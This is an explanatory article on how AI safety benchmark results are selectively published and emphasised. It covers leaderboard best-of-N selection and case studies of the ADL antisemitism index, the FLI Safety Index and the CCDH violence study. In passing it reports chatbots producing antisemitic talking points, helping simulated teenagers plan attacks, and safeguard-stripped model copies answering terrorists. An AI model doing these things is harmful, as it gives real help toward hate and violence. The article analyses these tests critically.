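# Selective publication of AI benchmark results and what the public learns about model safety

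## What does it mean to publish benchmark results selectively?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A mathematics benchmark, for example, might contain 500 problems and score each model by the percentage it solves. Selective publication means publishing some results and withholding others based on how good they are. The practice matters because people act on the scores. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that companies use benchmarks to advertise their models and users rely on them to choose models.

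A safety benchmark measures harmful, biased or otherwise unwanted behaviour rather than skill. It usually has a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, some of them requests for dangerous help, and the score is the share of replies that fail. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates of this kind. It also explains why a more capable model does not always score better on safety. OpenAI's GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2, released in 2019, yet a safety test may rate GPT-5 worse because GPT-2 is unable to design a weapon. So readers cannot reliably infer a model's safety scores from a company announcement that gives only skill scores.

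Most developers publish their results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which describes a model and its tests. Testing by the model's developer is called first-party evaluation, and testing by anyone else is called third-party evaluation. Third parties include university groups, government institutes, public leaderboards (rankings that add new models as they come out) and civil-society organisations such as the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism and ranks chatbots in its own index.

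The readers are just as varied. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments by the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) add regulators, funders and journalists, and note that scores reach consumers directly from leaderboards and indirectly through news coverage.

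Few of these readers can compare one source with another. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Developer-only reporting was less common for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for benchmarks of AI agents (15.1%). That could mean that outsiders test safety diligently or that developers publish few safety scores, and the percentage alone does not show which.

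### Where selection can happen

People make a series of choices after they run a test and before they publish a score. Each choice can be innocent, but it is also a chance to leave out a bad result.

Selective publication starts with the choice of models. An outside group decides which chatbots to test and which to include in its ranking. A developer decides which rivals to show beside its own product, and whether to use their current versions or last year's.

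Developers can also be selective about variants, the versions of a model they test before choosing which to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors vote between two anonymous replies, let a handful of companies test many variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Testing N variants or runs and reporting only the highest score is called best-of-N selection. It raises the reported score even when all N are equally good, because some score higher by chance. The leaderboard also did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one the public could use.

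Developers have even more room to be selective when they choose which benchmarks to report. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of its 56 benchmarks appeared in eleven commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Only three of the releases reported a bias benchmark from the set, and all three reported the same one, accuracy on a set of questions about social stereotypes called BBQ. A developer can also publish results for only the tasks in a benchmark on which its model does well, or write a new test. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on a mental-health benchmark for chatbots, describes a company releasing a model together with an evaluation on which that model scores best, probably because the company had the evaluation available during training. According to the paper, this can be benign, for example when the old tests have become too easy for a new model.

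Developers have opportunities to publish selectively, but it is less clear how much this inflates the public record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) divided benchmarks into those with a score published by at least one leading developer and those without. It estimated the models' capabilities from each group and compared the difference with what chance would produce. It found no statistically significant sign that developers were tuning for benchmarks or reporting strategically. This is evidence against the most cynical view, but the test was coarse. It counted a benchmark as reported once a developer had published a single score on it, so it could easily miss a company that left out its own worst results on a popular benchmark. The test also measured capabilities, and its findings may not hold for safety scores.

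Test settings are the conditions under which a model is tested, such as its prompts, tools, number of attempts and surrounding software. In safety tests, the most important setting is often whether the safeguards are on. Pre-mitigation results are measured before the developer applies safeguards such as refusal training and filters, and post-mitigation results are measured after. Both are useful, because the pre-mitigation score gives an idea of what someone who got around the safeguards could obtain, while the post-mitigation score is closer to what an ordinary user will get. A reader who sees only one of them, without a label, can badly misjudge how safe the model is.

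Grading is also a setting, because many benchmarks use a second language model as the judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) kept the prompts and replies fixed on one such benchmark, Arena-Hard, and varied only the judging. Repeating the same procedure changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts but moved the total by only about a point. Asking the judge for only a label lowered the total by 4.09 points.

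That one-point wobble is also why it matters which runs make it into print. Dave and colleagues built a simulation of the market for AI models, and to imitate public reporting they gave it a simple rule:

new published score = max(old published score, latest measurement)

Under this rule the published score never falls, and noise alone will raise it even if the model does not improve. The rule is their assumption, not a finding about any company. Still, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* reports that model releases do not give confidence intervals for their benchmark gains, so readers have little protection against this effect.

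The last choice is which number to put in the headline, whether that is the title, the summary, the press release or the table at the top. Busy readers may get no further. The policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said they had little time to piece together technical detail and wanted clear takeaways. Headline results also influence what other researchers study. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) drew part of its list of important benchmarks to check for errors from the headline capability tables in five developers' release reports, keeping those that at least two of the developers had cited.

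One remedy for most of this is preregistration, which means publicly recording, before running a test, what will be tested and how the results will be reported. Preregistration is rare. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a preregistration link, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though their automated collection may have missed some links.

### Selection, emphasis, fabrication and training on the test

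Selective emphasis means publishing all results but putting only some of them in the headline, summary or press release. It is milder than selective publication, which leaves some results out entirely. A patient reader can still find a weak result in a table on page 90, and a journalist or a rival eventually may.

Both terms refer to choices that depend on how the results turned out. A developer that drops a benchmark before running it, because the questions are faulty or too easy, is not being selective in this sense, but the two cases look alike from outside. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent releases such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 come without a score on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test on which several leading models already exceed 90%. The paper treats such gaps as often deliberate and not as evidence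 of poor results, but acknowledges that strategy, cost or positioning could also explain them.

Fabrication means publishing a number that no test produced, whereas in selective publication every published number can be true. Training on the test, usually called data contamination, is different from both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as training a model on benchmark questions that are later used to test it, which inflates the score. The developer did run the test and get the number, but the number partly reflects memorization. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists contamination and selective reporting as separate flaws.

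Selective publication, fabrication and memorisation each require a different check. Rerunning the test will tend to expose a made-up score, and a fresh set of questions will tend to expose a score that came from memorised answers. A developer that ran ten benchmarks and published the best three can pass both checks, and someone can detect the omission only with a record of the other seven.

Selective publication can become misdescription even when no number is invented. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Even if each score was accurate for the variant that earned it, a reader who saw the scores in one column under one name would wrongly believe that a single model achieved them all.

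### Four chatbots and four true figures

An invented example shows how far apart honest summaries can lie. Suppose a group sends the same prompts to four chatbots, which between them have the whole market:

| Chatbot | Harmful replies | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 60% |
| C | 15% | 25% |
| D | 40% | 10% |

The group could truthfully put any of the following in its headline.

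| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | the lowest rate | How well can a chatbot now on the market do on this test? |
| 16.75% | (2 + 10 + 15 + 40) ÷ 4 | What rate should someone expect who picks one of the four at random? |
| 13.85% | (0.05 × 2) + (0.60 × 10) + (0.25 × 15) + (0.10 × 40) | What share of all replies would be harmful if every user sent the same number of prompts like these? |
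| 40% | the highest rate | How bad is the worst chatbot people can choose? |

Chatbot A's 2% failure rate is useful to know because it shows that a low rate is achievable and gives the makers of the other three chatbots something to explain. But it is a very poor description of what people actually use, since 95% of users have a chatbot that fails at least five times as often. Chatbot A contributes 0.1 of the 13.85 points in the weighted mean, or less than 1% of the harmful replies. Chatbot D has only twice as many users but contributes 4 points, or about 29%.

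The weighted mean also doesn't suit every purpose, because it takes market shares as given, and someone who wants harmful help can go to D. The 40% figure is more informative about deliberate misuse, while a parent choosing a chatbot for a child needs the four separate rates and can ignore every summary. The group is practicing selective emphasis if it leads with 2% but prints the full table below, and selective publication if it reports only the 2% because it is the best result.

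None of the four figures measures how often a model causes harm in everyday use. Benchmark authors often write prompts to provoke failures, while people usually ask for things like recipes or help with an email. So 13.85% does not mean that roughly one in seven everyday replies is harmful. Yu and colleagues show that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk after accounting for how common the dangerous prompts are in real use. The figures also leave out severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of harm, so A's 2% could consist of weapon instructions while C's 15% could be mostly insults.

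### Why safety scores are harder to check from experience

A buyer who doubts a model's skill score can try the model. A programmer can run its code to see whether it works, and researchers can do the same at scale. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* compared how often code changes were accepted from developers who had switched to a newer model, in the seven days before and after its release. The gains on coding benchmarks did not show up in accepted work. The reason is debatable (the older model may already have been good enough for the tasks people gave it), but researchers were able to run the check.

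Safety failures are much harder to observe this way, mostly because they are rare. If one chatbot gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 prompts and another once in 10,000, someone who sends 100 ordinary prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure from the first and a 1% chance from the second. Roughly nine in ten such users of the first chatbot would see nothing wrong and have no reason to suspect that it fails ten times as often.

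The harm also often falls on someone other than the user. A person who gets working instructions for a fraud has no reason to complain, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A job applicant turned down by a biased screening tool can't see the pattern across thousands of applicants. Even an expert who reads a reply may be unsure whether it is harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*, and one said that clinical psychiatrists had struggled to identify harm within their own field.

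Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with some car repairs and medical treatments. Dave and colleagues apply the term to AI models in general and treat benchmark scores as a stand-in for the quality consumers cannot assess, but the term seems to fit a model's safety better than its skill.

Developers are in a much better position than the public to know how a model fails. The industry participants in Li and colleagues' small study used red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback for their own safety evaluations, rather than relying on published benchmarks. If a model fails once in every 1,000 replies, a company that serves a million replies has about a thousand failures in its logs, while most of its users have never seen one.

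## What happened when the Anti-Defamation League led with the best chatbot?

On 28 January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) published its AI Index, which ranks six chatbots by how well they recognise and answer antisemitic and extremist material. Claude, made by Anthropic, came first with 80 points out of 100. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came last with 21. The ADL printed both scores in its full report, but in the press release it praised Claude and left out Grok's score and rank. This selective emphasis is unusually easy to study because anyone can compare the report, the release and the news stories.

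### How the ADL tested six chatbots

The ADL described its method in the press release, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with the six models between August and October 2025. The chats covered 37 sub-categories in three content areas:

- "Anti-Jewish" material consists of classic antisemitic tropes, such as Holocaust denial or the claim that Jews control the banks.
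- "Anti-Zionist" material targets Zionists or Zionism, and the ADL counts it as a form of antisemitism.
- "Extremist" material comes from extremist movements across the political spectrum, and some of it is antisemitic too.

The researchers used five types of interaction: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, requests to summarise a document, and images to interpret. Human and AI evaluators then assessed the replies.

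In JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, Daniel Kelley, who runs the ADL's centre for technology and society, gave two examples of the prompts. In one, researchers gave the models an article denying the Holocaust and asked for a summary and talking points to support it. In the other, they showed the models a magazine cover blaming Zionists for the September 11 attacks and asked for supporting talking points, which many supplied. Models scored higher for refusing and explaining why than for complying.

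Chatbots earn credit on the Index for arguing back as well as for declining to help. Kelley told JNS that models should push back on harmful tropes, not just reject the prompt. Someone who thinks a short refusal is enough might score the same replies differently.

The overall scores were as follows.

| Chatbot | Developer | Overall score | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 80 | +32 |
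| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 57 | +9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 50 | +2 |
| Gemini | Google | 49 | +1 |
| Llama | Meta | 31 | −17 |
| Grok | xAI | 21 | −27 |

The mean score is 48, or 41.6 without Claude. The one-point gap between DeepSeek and Gemini means little, because regrading alone can change a total by that much on other benchmarks. The 59-point gap between Claude and Grok is too large to dismiss for that reason.

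The models did best on anti-Jewish tropes, less well on anti-Zionist material and worst on extremism, where the ADL said that even Claude had room to improve. Kelley suggested to JNS that AI companies focus more on catastrophic harms, such as help with building a bomb, than on the particular ideas of extremist groups. Across the types of interaction tested, the models on average handled survey questions best and document summaries worst.

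Grok is an extreme example of this. According to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’*, the ADL gave each chatbot 15 tests, apparently one for each combination of three content areas and five types of interaction. Grok aced the survey on anti-Jewish bias and was nearly perfect on the anti-Zionist one, but scored zero on five other tests. If all 15 tests counted equally (the ADL may have weighted them differently), Grok's overall score of 21 would mean 315 points in total. Almost 200 of those would come from the two surveys, leaving an average of about 9 points on the other 13 tests.

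A group that had run only those two surveys could therefore have truthfully reported that Grok was close to perfect. The ADL deserves credit for testing more widely. It also didn't soften the result in the full report, where it wrote that Grok's zeros "indicate complete failure to recognize harmful material" (quoted in Gizmodo).

### What went into the press release

The ADL gave the press release a neutral headline about the "varied ability" of six models. Directly below, it added that Claude "outperforms peers". A paragraph headed "Stand-out performance from Claude" gives the score of 80, and a later bullet point praises Claude again. The release names Claude six times and Grok only once, in the list of models tested.

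In its release, the ADL put gaps in all six models at the top of its key findings, and its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, said that all of them struggle with extremist content. A careful reader would learn that no chatbot did well everywhere, but not that the best model scored almost four times as high as the worst, or which model was the worst. The ADL also reported that "some models" responded to fairly simple prompts with harmful content, including a YouTube script about "Jewish-controlled central banks", but it did not identify the models.

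The ADL gave a score only for Claude. This benefited Meta as well as xAI, because Meta's score of 31 and Grok's score of 21 were not publicized. Google and OpenAI, whose scores were close to the mean, received neither praise nor blame.

The release did point readers to the full Index. The experiments on readers discussed later bear on how many of them would open it.

### Who put Grok in the headline

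Journalists did not simply copy the ADL's emphasis. A count of eight news headlines about the Index shows how they split:

- Three called Grok the worst. They were the headlines in Tom's Guide, in 24 Канал's *Grok назвали самым антисемитским на рынке искусственного интеллекта* (a Ukrainian outlet's story whose title means "Grok named the most antisemitic on the AI market") and in the Jewish newspaper *The Algemeiner*, where Swindle, in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*, went on to name Claude as the best.
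- One, in Gizmodo, was about Musk, with Grok in the line underneath.
- One, in Jewish Insider (2026), named only Claude.
- Three named no chatbot. They were the headlines in JNS, in The Australian Jewish News' *New ADL study on LLMs* and in a Jewish community paper in Louisville, Kentucky, whose editor wrote *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism*.

Grok appeared in three of the eight headlines, or four if Gizmodo's second line counts, and Claude appeared in two. All three general and technology outlets led with Grok or its owner, while only one of the five Jewish outlets did.

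Eight headlines are a small sample, and they came from a search, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all coverage led with Grok or how many people read it. They do show that the ADL's choice of emphasis did not determine how news outlets framed the story. But Grok was already in the news. Swindle notes that the European Union had opened an investigation that same week into sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, and that 35 state attorneys general had written to xAI about them. Editors therefore had a reason to look for Grok in the ranking that they might not have had for a less notorious chatbot in last place.

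The headlines also only roughly reflect what the articles contained. JNS named no chatbot at the top but listed all six scores, and Jewish Insider reported Grok's last place in the text. The Louisville article is the clearest example of coverage that kept the press release's emphasis. Adler reproduced long passages of the release and interviewed an ADL researcher, but his text never mentions that Grok came last. A graphic comparing the models ran with the article.

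Other writers exaggerated in the opposite direction. Gizmodo called Grok "the most anti-Semitic chatbot", and 24 Канал used much the same phrase. The ADL had measured how well chatbots detect and counter hateful material that users show them, which differs somewhat from how much hatred they produce unprompted. The phrase has some basis, since the ADL wrote that some of Grok's replies "validated rather than countered biased narratives", but a chatbot can also lose points on this test by summarising a bad article without comment.

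The Index reached policy readers in a similar form. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public database of AI incidents, and its entry for the Index is titled *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, also mentions deepfake images. The ADL listed no image-generation tests, and its image tasks involved interpreting pictures.

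### The case for leading with the best

The ADL told The Verge, a technology news site, that it had put a strong performance first to show what is possible when companies invest in safeguards.

One good reason to lead with the best chatbot is that it makes poor scores harder to excuse. A company can claim that the task is too hard, that extremist language is too varied, or that a stricter model would annoy ordinary users, but Claude, a commercial chatbot on sale at the same time, scored 80. The comparison also changes how scores in the middle look. Google's 49 looks respectable beside Grok's 21 but mediocre beside Claude's 80. If every story is about the worst chatbot, four other companies may face little pressure to improve.

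Starting with praise also fits the ADL's aim of getting engineers to use its prompts. Kelley told JNS that technology companies had tackled antisemitism on social media only after "the horse had left the barn", and that with AI it was still early enough to do better. Morgan Clark, an assistant research director at the ADL, told Adler that the ADL had contacted the companies behind all the models in the Index and that most were very interested in the findings and the prompts.

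But the ADL did not test the causal claim in this explanation. "Our research doesn't answer why some models did better than others," Clark said. She hypothesized that Anthropic takes safety very seriously and that its score might reflect this. The Index shows that a score of 80 is achievable, but not that investment in safeguards produced it or that xAI would reach it by spending more.

### The case for naming the worst

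The ADL's intended audiences for the Index included educators, schools, parents and everyday users as well as AI companies. On a web page titled *Accountability is Critical to Safer, More Responsible AI*, the ADL offers educators and caregivers a guide to using the Index when they decide whether to adopt AI.

The winner's name is enough for some of these readers, such as a school that can buy any chatbot and so can choose Claude. Many people have less choice. Parents may want to know whether the chatbot their teenager already uses is one of the bad ones, and they can't learn that from the press release unless the chatbot is Claude. JNS cites Pew Research Center data that 64% of American teenagers have used AI chatbots and 28% use them every day. Clark herself told Adler that children will probably find a way to use AI even if their parents and schools ban it. If so, a warning about the weakest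 chatbot is at least as useful to a parent as a recommendation of the strongest.

The ADL could have achieved both aims by keeping its paragraph on Claude and adding one sentence with the other five scores. Claude would have been just as clear an example. Swindle's headline in *The Algemeiner* named both the worst and the best chatbot in sixteen words. The ADL's explanation is a decent reason to put Claude first, but a weak reason to leave Grok's result out of the release.

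### Did Elon Musk have anything to do with it?

Some critics have linked the omission to the ADL's dealings with Musk, which Gizmodo recounts. In 2022, as Musk was preparing to buy Twitter, Greenblatt called him "the Henry Ford of our time", even though the ADL had fought Ford's antisemitic newspaper in the 1920s. Musk later accused the ADL of trying to kill Twitter by encouraging advertisers to leave. The ADL nonetheless defended him in 2025 after he made gestures that looked to many people like Nazi salutes at an event following Donald Trump's inauguration. Gizmodo describes some of this as an attempt to win Musk's favour, but does not claim that the ADL wrote the press release to protect him.

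The best evidence for the suspicion is probably the ADL's own earlier work. In March 2025 it published *Generating Hate*, a study of four models that did not include Grok. In the key findings, the ADL singled out a weak performer, Meta's Llama, for "pronounced" anti-Jewish and anti-Israel biases. So it had no settled habit of highlighting only the best model. Ten months later, it did not single out Musk's Grok, which ranked last.

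However, the ADL also left Llama's score out of the release, and Llama had again done badly in the Index. If the ADL was shielding Musk, it was shielding Meta too, and a general change of tone would explain both omissions at least as well. The ADL had also criticized Grok by name in July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, calling its output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic, plain and simple", as DW reported. The ADL printed Grok's score of 21 in a public report, which makes it less likely that it wanted to bury the result.

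The ADL's relationship with Musk doesn't settle the question either. According to Gizmodo, within months of the ADL defending him, Musk was claiming that it "hates Christians". That could mean that the ADL had no friendship left to protect, or that it was tired of fighting him. No known document or testimony ties the wording of the release to Musk. The history makes the suspicion understandable, but the ADL's stated reason explains the facts about as well.

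### How far to trust the ranking itself

The most disputed part of the Index is the "anti-Zionist" category. Clark told Adler that the ADL defines antisemitism as including both anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist bias, and that researchers sometimes replaced "the Jews" with "Zionists" in statements such as "The Jews caused 9/11". Many people, including some Jewish critics of Zionism, reject the broader definition. Fortune (2026) covered the same dispute over the ADL's yearly count of antisemitic incidents. The ADL says it takes care not to conflate general criticism of Israel with antisemitism, but it treats the vilification of Zionism as antisemitic. Aryeh Tuchman, who used to lead the ADL centre that produces the count, told Fortune that this approach comes from genuine concern for the safety of American Jews, and that many people would disagree with it.

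How much this matters depends on the prompt. Most critics of the ADL would presumably also want a chatbot to reject the claim that Zionists carried out the September 11 attacks, but they might object if it lost points for setting out a serious argument against Zionism. Readers who reject the anti-Zionist category need to see the anti-Jewish and extremist scores separately, which a press release with a single overall number doesn't let them do.

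The prompts may also not have been typical. The ADL says it designed the tests to reflect average users, not people trying to cause harm. But few average users ask for talking points in favour of Holocaust denial, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday replies.

The ranking was also dated by the time it came out. Gizmodo lists the models tested as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had come out too late to be considered in that December edition. At least four of the six companies had therefore released a newer model before the ADL published. The ADL acknowledged that its results "capture a moment in time" and that a new test might produce different ones. But it wrote "Claude" rather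 than "Claude Sonnet 4" in the release, so a parent reading it in February 2026 would naturally assume that the score applied to the version of Claude available then.

The articles by Gizmodo, JNS, Swindle and Adler include no reply from xAI to the Index. The company did respond to the outcry of July 2025, saying it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, according to DW. The ADL began its tests the following month. Grok's score of 21 suggests that xAI's changes did not carry over to the ADL's prompts, though a filter on public posts might not have applied to private chats.

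Clark told Adler that the ADL was thinking about "perhaps updating the Index" with more models and categories. No second edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so nobody can yet check whether the companies responded to Claude's example as the ADL hoped. In July 2026, the ADL published a separate study comparing chatbots' answers in English and Persian. The study covered four platforms and 800 responses, according to Кенер (2026) in *Чат-боты с ИИ не могут выявить антисемитизм на фарси*, a Russian-language article for the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva. The key finding, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*, was that the chatbots were "without exception" worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English.

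## How do other outside groups report the best and the worst models?

The ADL gave a score only for the winner, but most other groups that test or grade AI systems do not. Some publish every grade, some open with a count of how many chatbots failed, and some issue one warning for a whole class of products. A few do not name the models. Three of the groups below also ranked Anthropic or one of its models first, as the ADL did, but they reported this to the public in very different ways.

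### Grading companies from A to F

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Only four of the indicators are safety benchmarks. A panel of seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

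| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Grade for "current harms" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F |

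The institute named the best and worst companies in its first three key findings, which are that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay on top, that Meta improved while xAI got worse, and that Mistral came "dead last". Journalists again chose their own emphasis. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with a finding from further down the institute's list, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) led with the best grade to show how low it was. Emphasis also differed for the December 2025 edition. The press release by Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, named no company in its headline, while the headline of Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst grades possible.

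Publishing a grade for every domain lets readers ignore the overall grade when it doesn't measure what they want to know. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results "stronger than expected", and the company earned a C− for current harms. It got an F for risk assessment and a D− overall. OpenAI had some of the strongest benchmark results of the nine companies but only a C for current harms, because reviewers also weighed lawsuits over the deaths of users. The overall grade is not a measure of how safely a chatbot replies, as eWEEK also warned.

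The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades, because small differences in how a few experts judged the evidence could have changed Anthropic's or OpenAI's letter. The letters are consistent with rounding down, with a B− starting at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3. Under that rule, Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute also gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in the text beside it.

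A company can also get a poor grade by staying silent. The institute relies mainly on public information and admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It also sent the companies a survey, which Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and controllable. A company might run a careful safety programme and still disagree with that statement. The institute therefore gives companies some credit for cooperating with it, though the effect on the ranking is probably small, since both indicators belong to a ten-indicator domain that makes up a sixth of the overall score.

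### First place with a C+

The Future of Life Institute asked its experts to grade companies against absolute standards rather than on a curve, so the grades show whether any company is good enough as well as which one is ahead. Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six domains, but its overall grade was only a C+. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best grade, a D+, in the domain the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

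This table could reasonably be headlined "Anthropic is the safest of nine AI companies" or "No AI company earned a B for safety." A customer who has to choose one of the nine needs the first headline, but a legislator deciding whether the industry can regulate itself would learn very little from it and needs the second.

A company's rank can also change when the company hardly does. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December and July, but its grade only went from D to D+. Four companies had shared a D in December, so there was little distance between fourth and sixth place. One of the four, xAI, fell from fourth to seventh, which moved Meta up a place. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, only Meta got a higher grade, while three kept the same grade and four got a lower one. Mistral's arrival in last place put one more company below each of the others without making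 any of them safer.

Absolute grades also have a weakness, because someone has to set the standard and it can change. For the July edition, one new expert joined the panel, and the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Some of the fall in grades since December could come from those changes.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium whose members include AI developers, used both relative and fixed standards in AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots that it released in December 2024. It gave each system one of five grades. The four lower grades, from Poor to Very Good, depended on how often the system's replies broke the benchmark's rules compared with those of a set of reference models. Only the top grade, Excellent, had a fixed threshold, with fewer than 0.1% of replies breaking the rules. A grade of Good therefore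 meant that a system was about as safe as the reference models, but a buyer who took the word in its everyday sense would think MLCommons had judged the system safe enough to use.

### Counting the chatbots that fail

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used neither the best score nor the worst as its headline when it published *Killer Apps*, a study with the broadcaster CNN, in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. They included clues to the user's motives, such as racist language, before asking about places to attack and weapons to use.

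The main results, as the security association ASIS reported them, were:

- Eight of the ten chatbots helped the would-be attacker in more than half of their replies.
- Perplexity helped in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%.
- Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half of the time.
- Claude was the only one that consistently discouraged the user from attacking, which it did in 76% of its replies.

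Judging by the summary in MLex's *Perplexity, Meta AI likely to help in planning violence, advocacy group says* (2026), CCDH put the count first, then the two worst chatbots, then the two best. This order gives readers a fairly accurate picture in three sentences, because they learn how common the problem is, how bad it gets, and that at least one product does much better.

But "eight in ten" depends on CCDH's cutoff. The eight would include a chatbot that helped in 51% of its replies but not one that helped in 49%. My AI and Claude both fell below the cutoff, though only Claude argued against the attack with any consistency. The count also doesn't reflect how many people use each chatbot.

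The order of the two worst chatbots means even less. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the study as eye-opening but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The researchers collected 720 replies, or 72 per chatbot if divided evenly, so the gap between 97% and 100% would be two replies. The gap between either of those chatbots and Claude is far too large to be explained by a few replies.

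Some coverage followed neither CCDH's order nor the scores. Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article, named three well-known chatbots in its headline and left out Perplexity, which had the worst result. That choice is defensible because more readers use ChatGPT, but a reader who saw only the headline would probably assume those three had done worst.

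CCDH itself later simplified the finding. In its March summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, it wrote that eight in ten chatbots were "regularly willing" to assist. In October its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, testified before the New York City Council. In its account of the hearing, relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), CCDH wrote that eight in ten "helped plan violent attacks". Taken literally, the new wording implies that the other two gave no help, but CCDH had found only that they refused more than half of the time. The figure was also at least seven months old by then, and companies may have changed their chatbots since. CCDH ended the same account by asking for donations, saying that public support keeps it independent. Independence from technology companies is valuable, but raising money this way also gives a group a reason to prefer its most alarming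 number.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet, also published test results in October 2026. It asked AI models 627 questions that a terrorist would need answered to carry out an attack. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that it tested 162 models and ranked 134, and that only two passed, both made by Anthropic. Twenty-four models gave a complete answer to a user who said he was a terrorist and intended to cause mass harm.

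The pass rates of two out of 134 and two out of ten aren't directly comparable, because the two studies counted different things. CCDH tested consumer products. Tech Against Terrorism also included open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and copies whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. These copies did worst. Because people can make any number of them, the share of models that fail depends heavily on how many copies a tester includes. The number of models that pass is more robust, since adding another such copy doesn't change it.

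### One warning for a whole group of products

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit best known for telling parents which films suit their children, gives AI products a risk level instead of a rank. It describes these ratings as "nutrition" labels in its *AI Risk Assessments*, which list products including Claude, Perplexity, Character.AI and two versions of Gemini for young people. It judges them against eight principles, such as fairness, privacy and keeping children safe.

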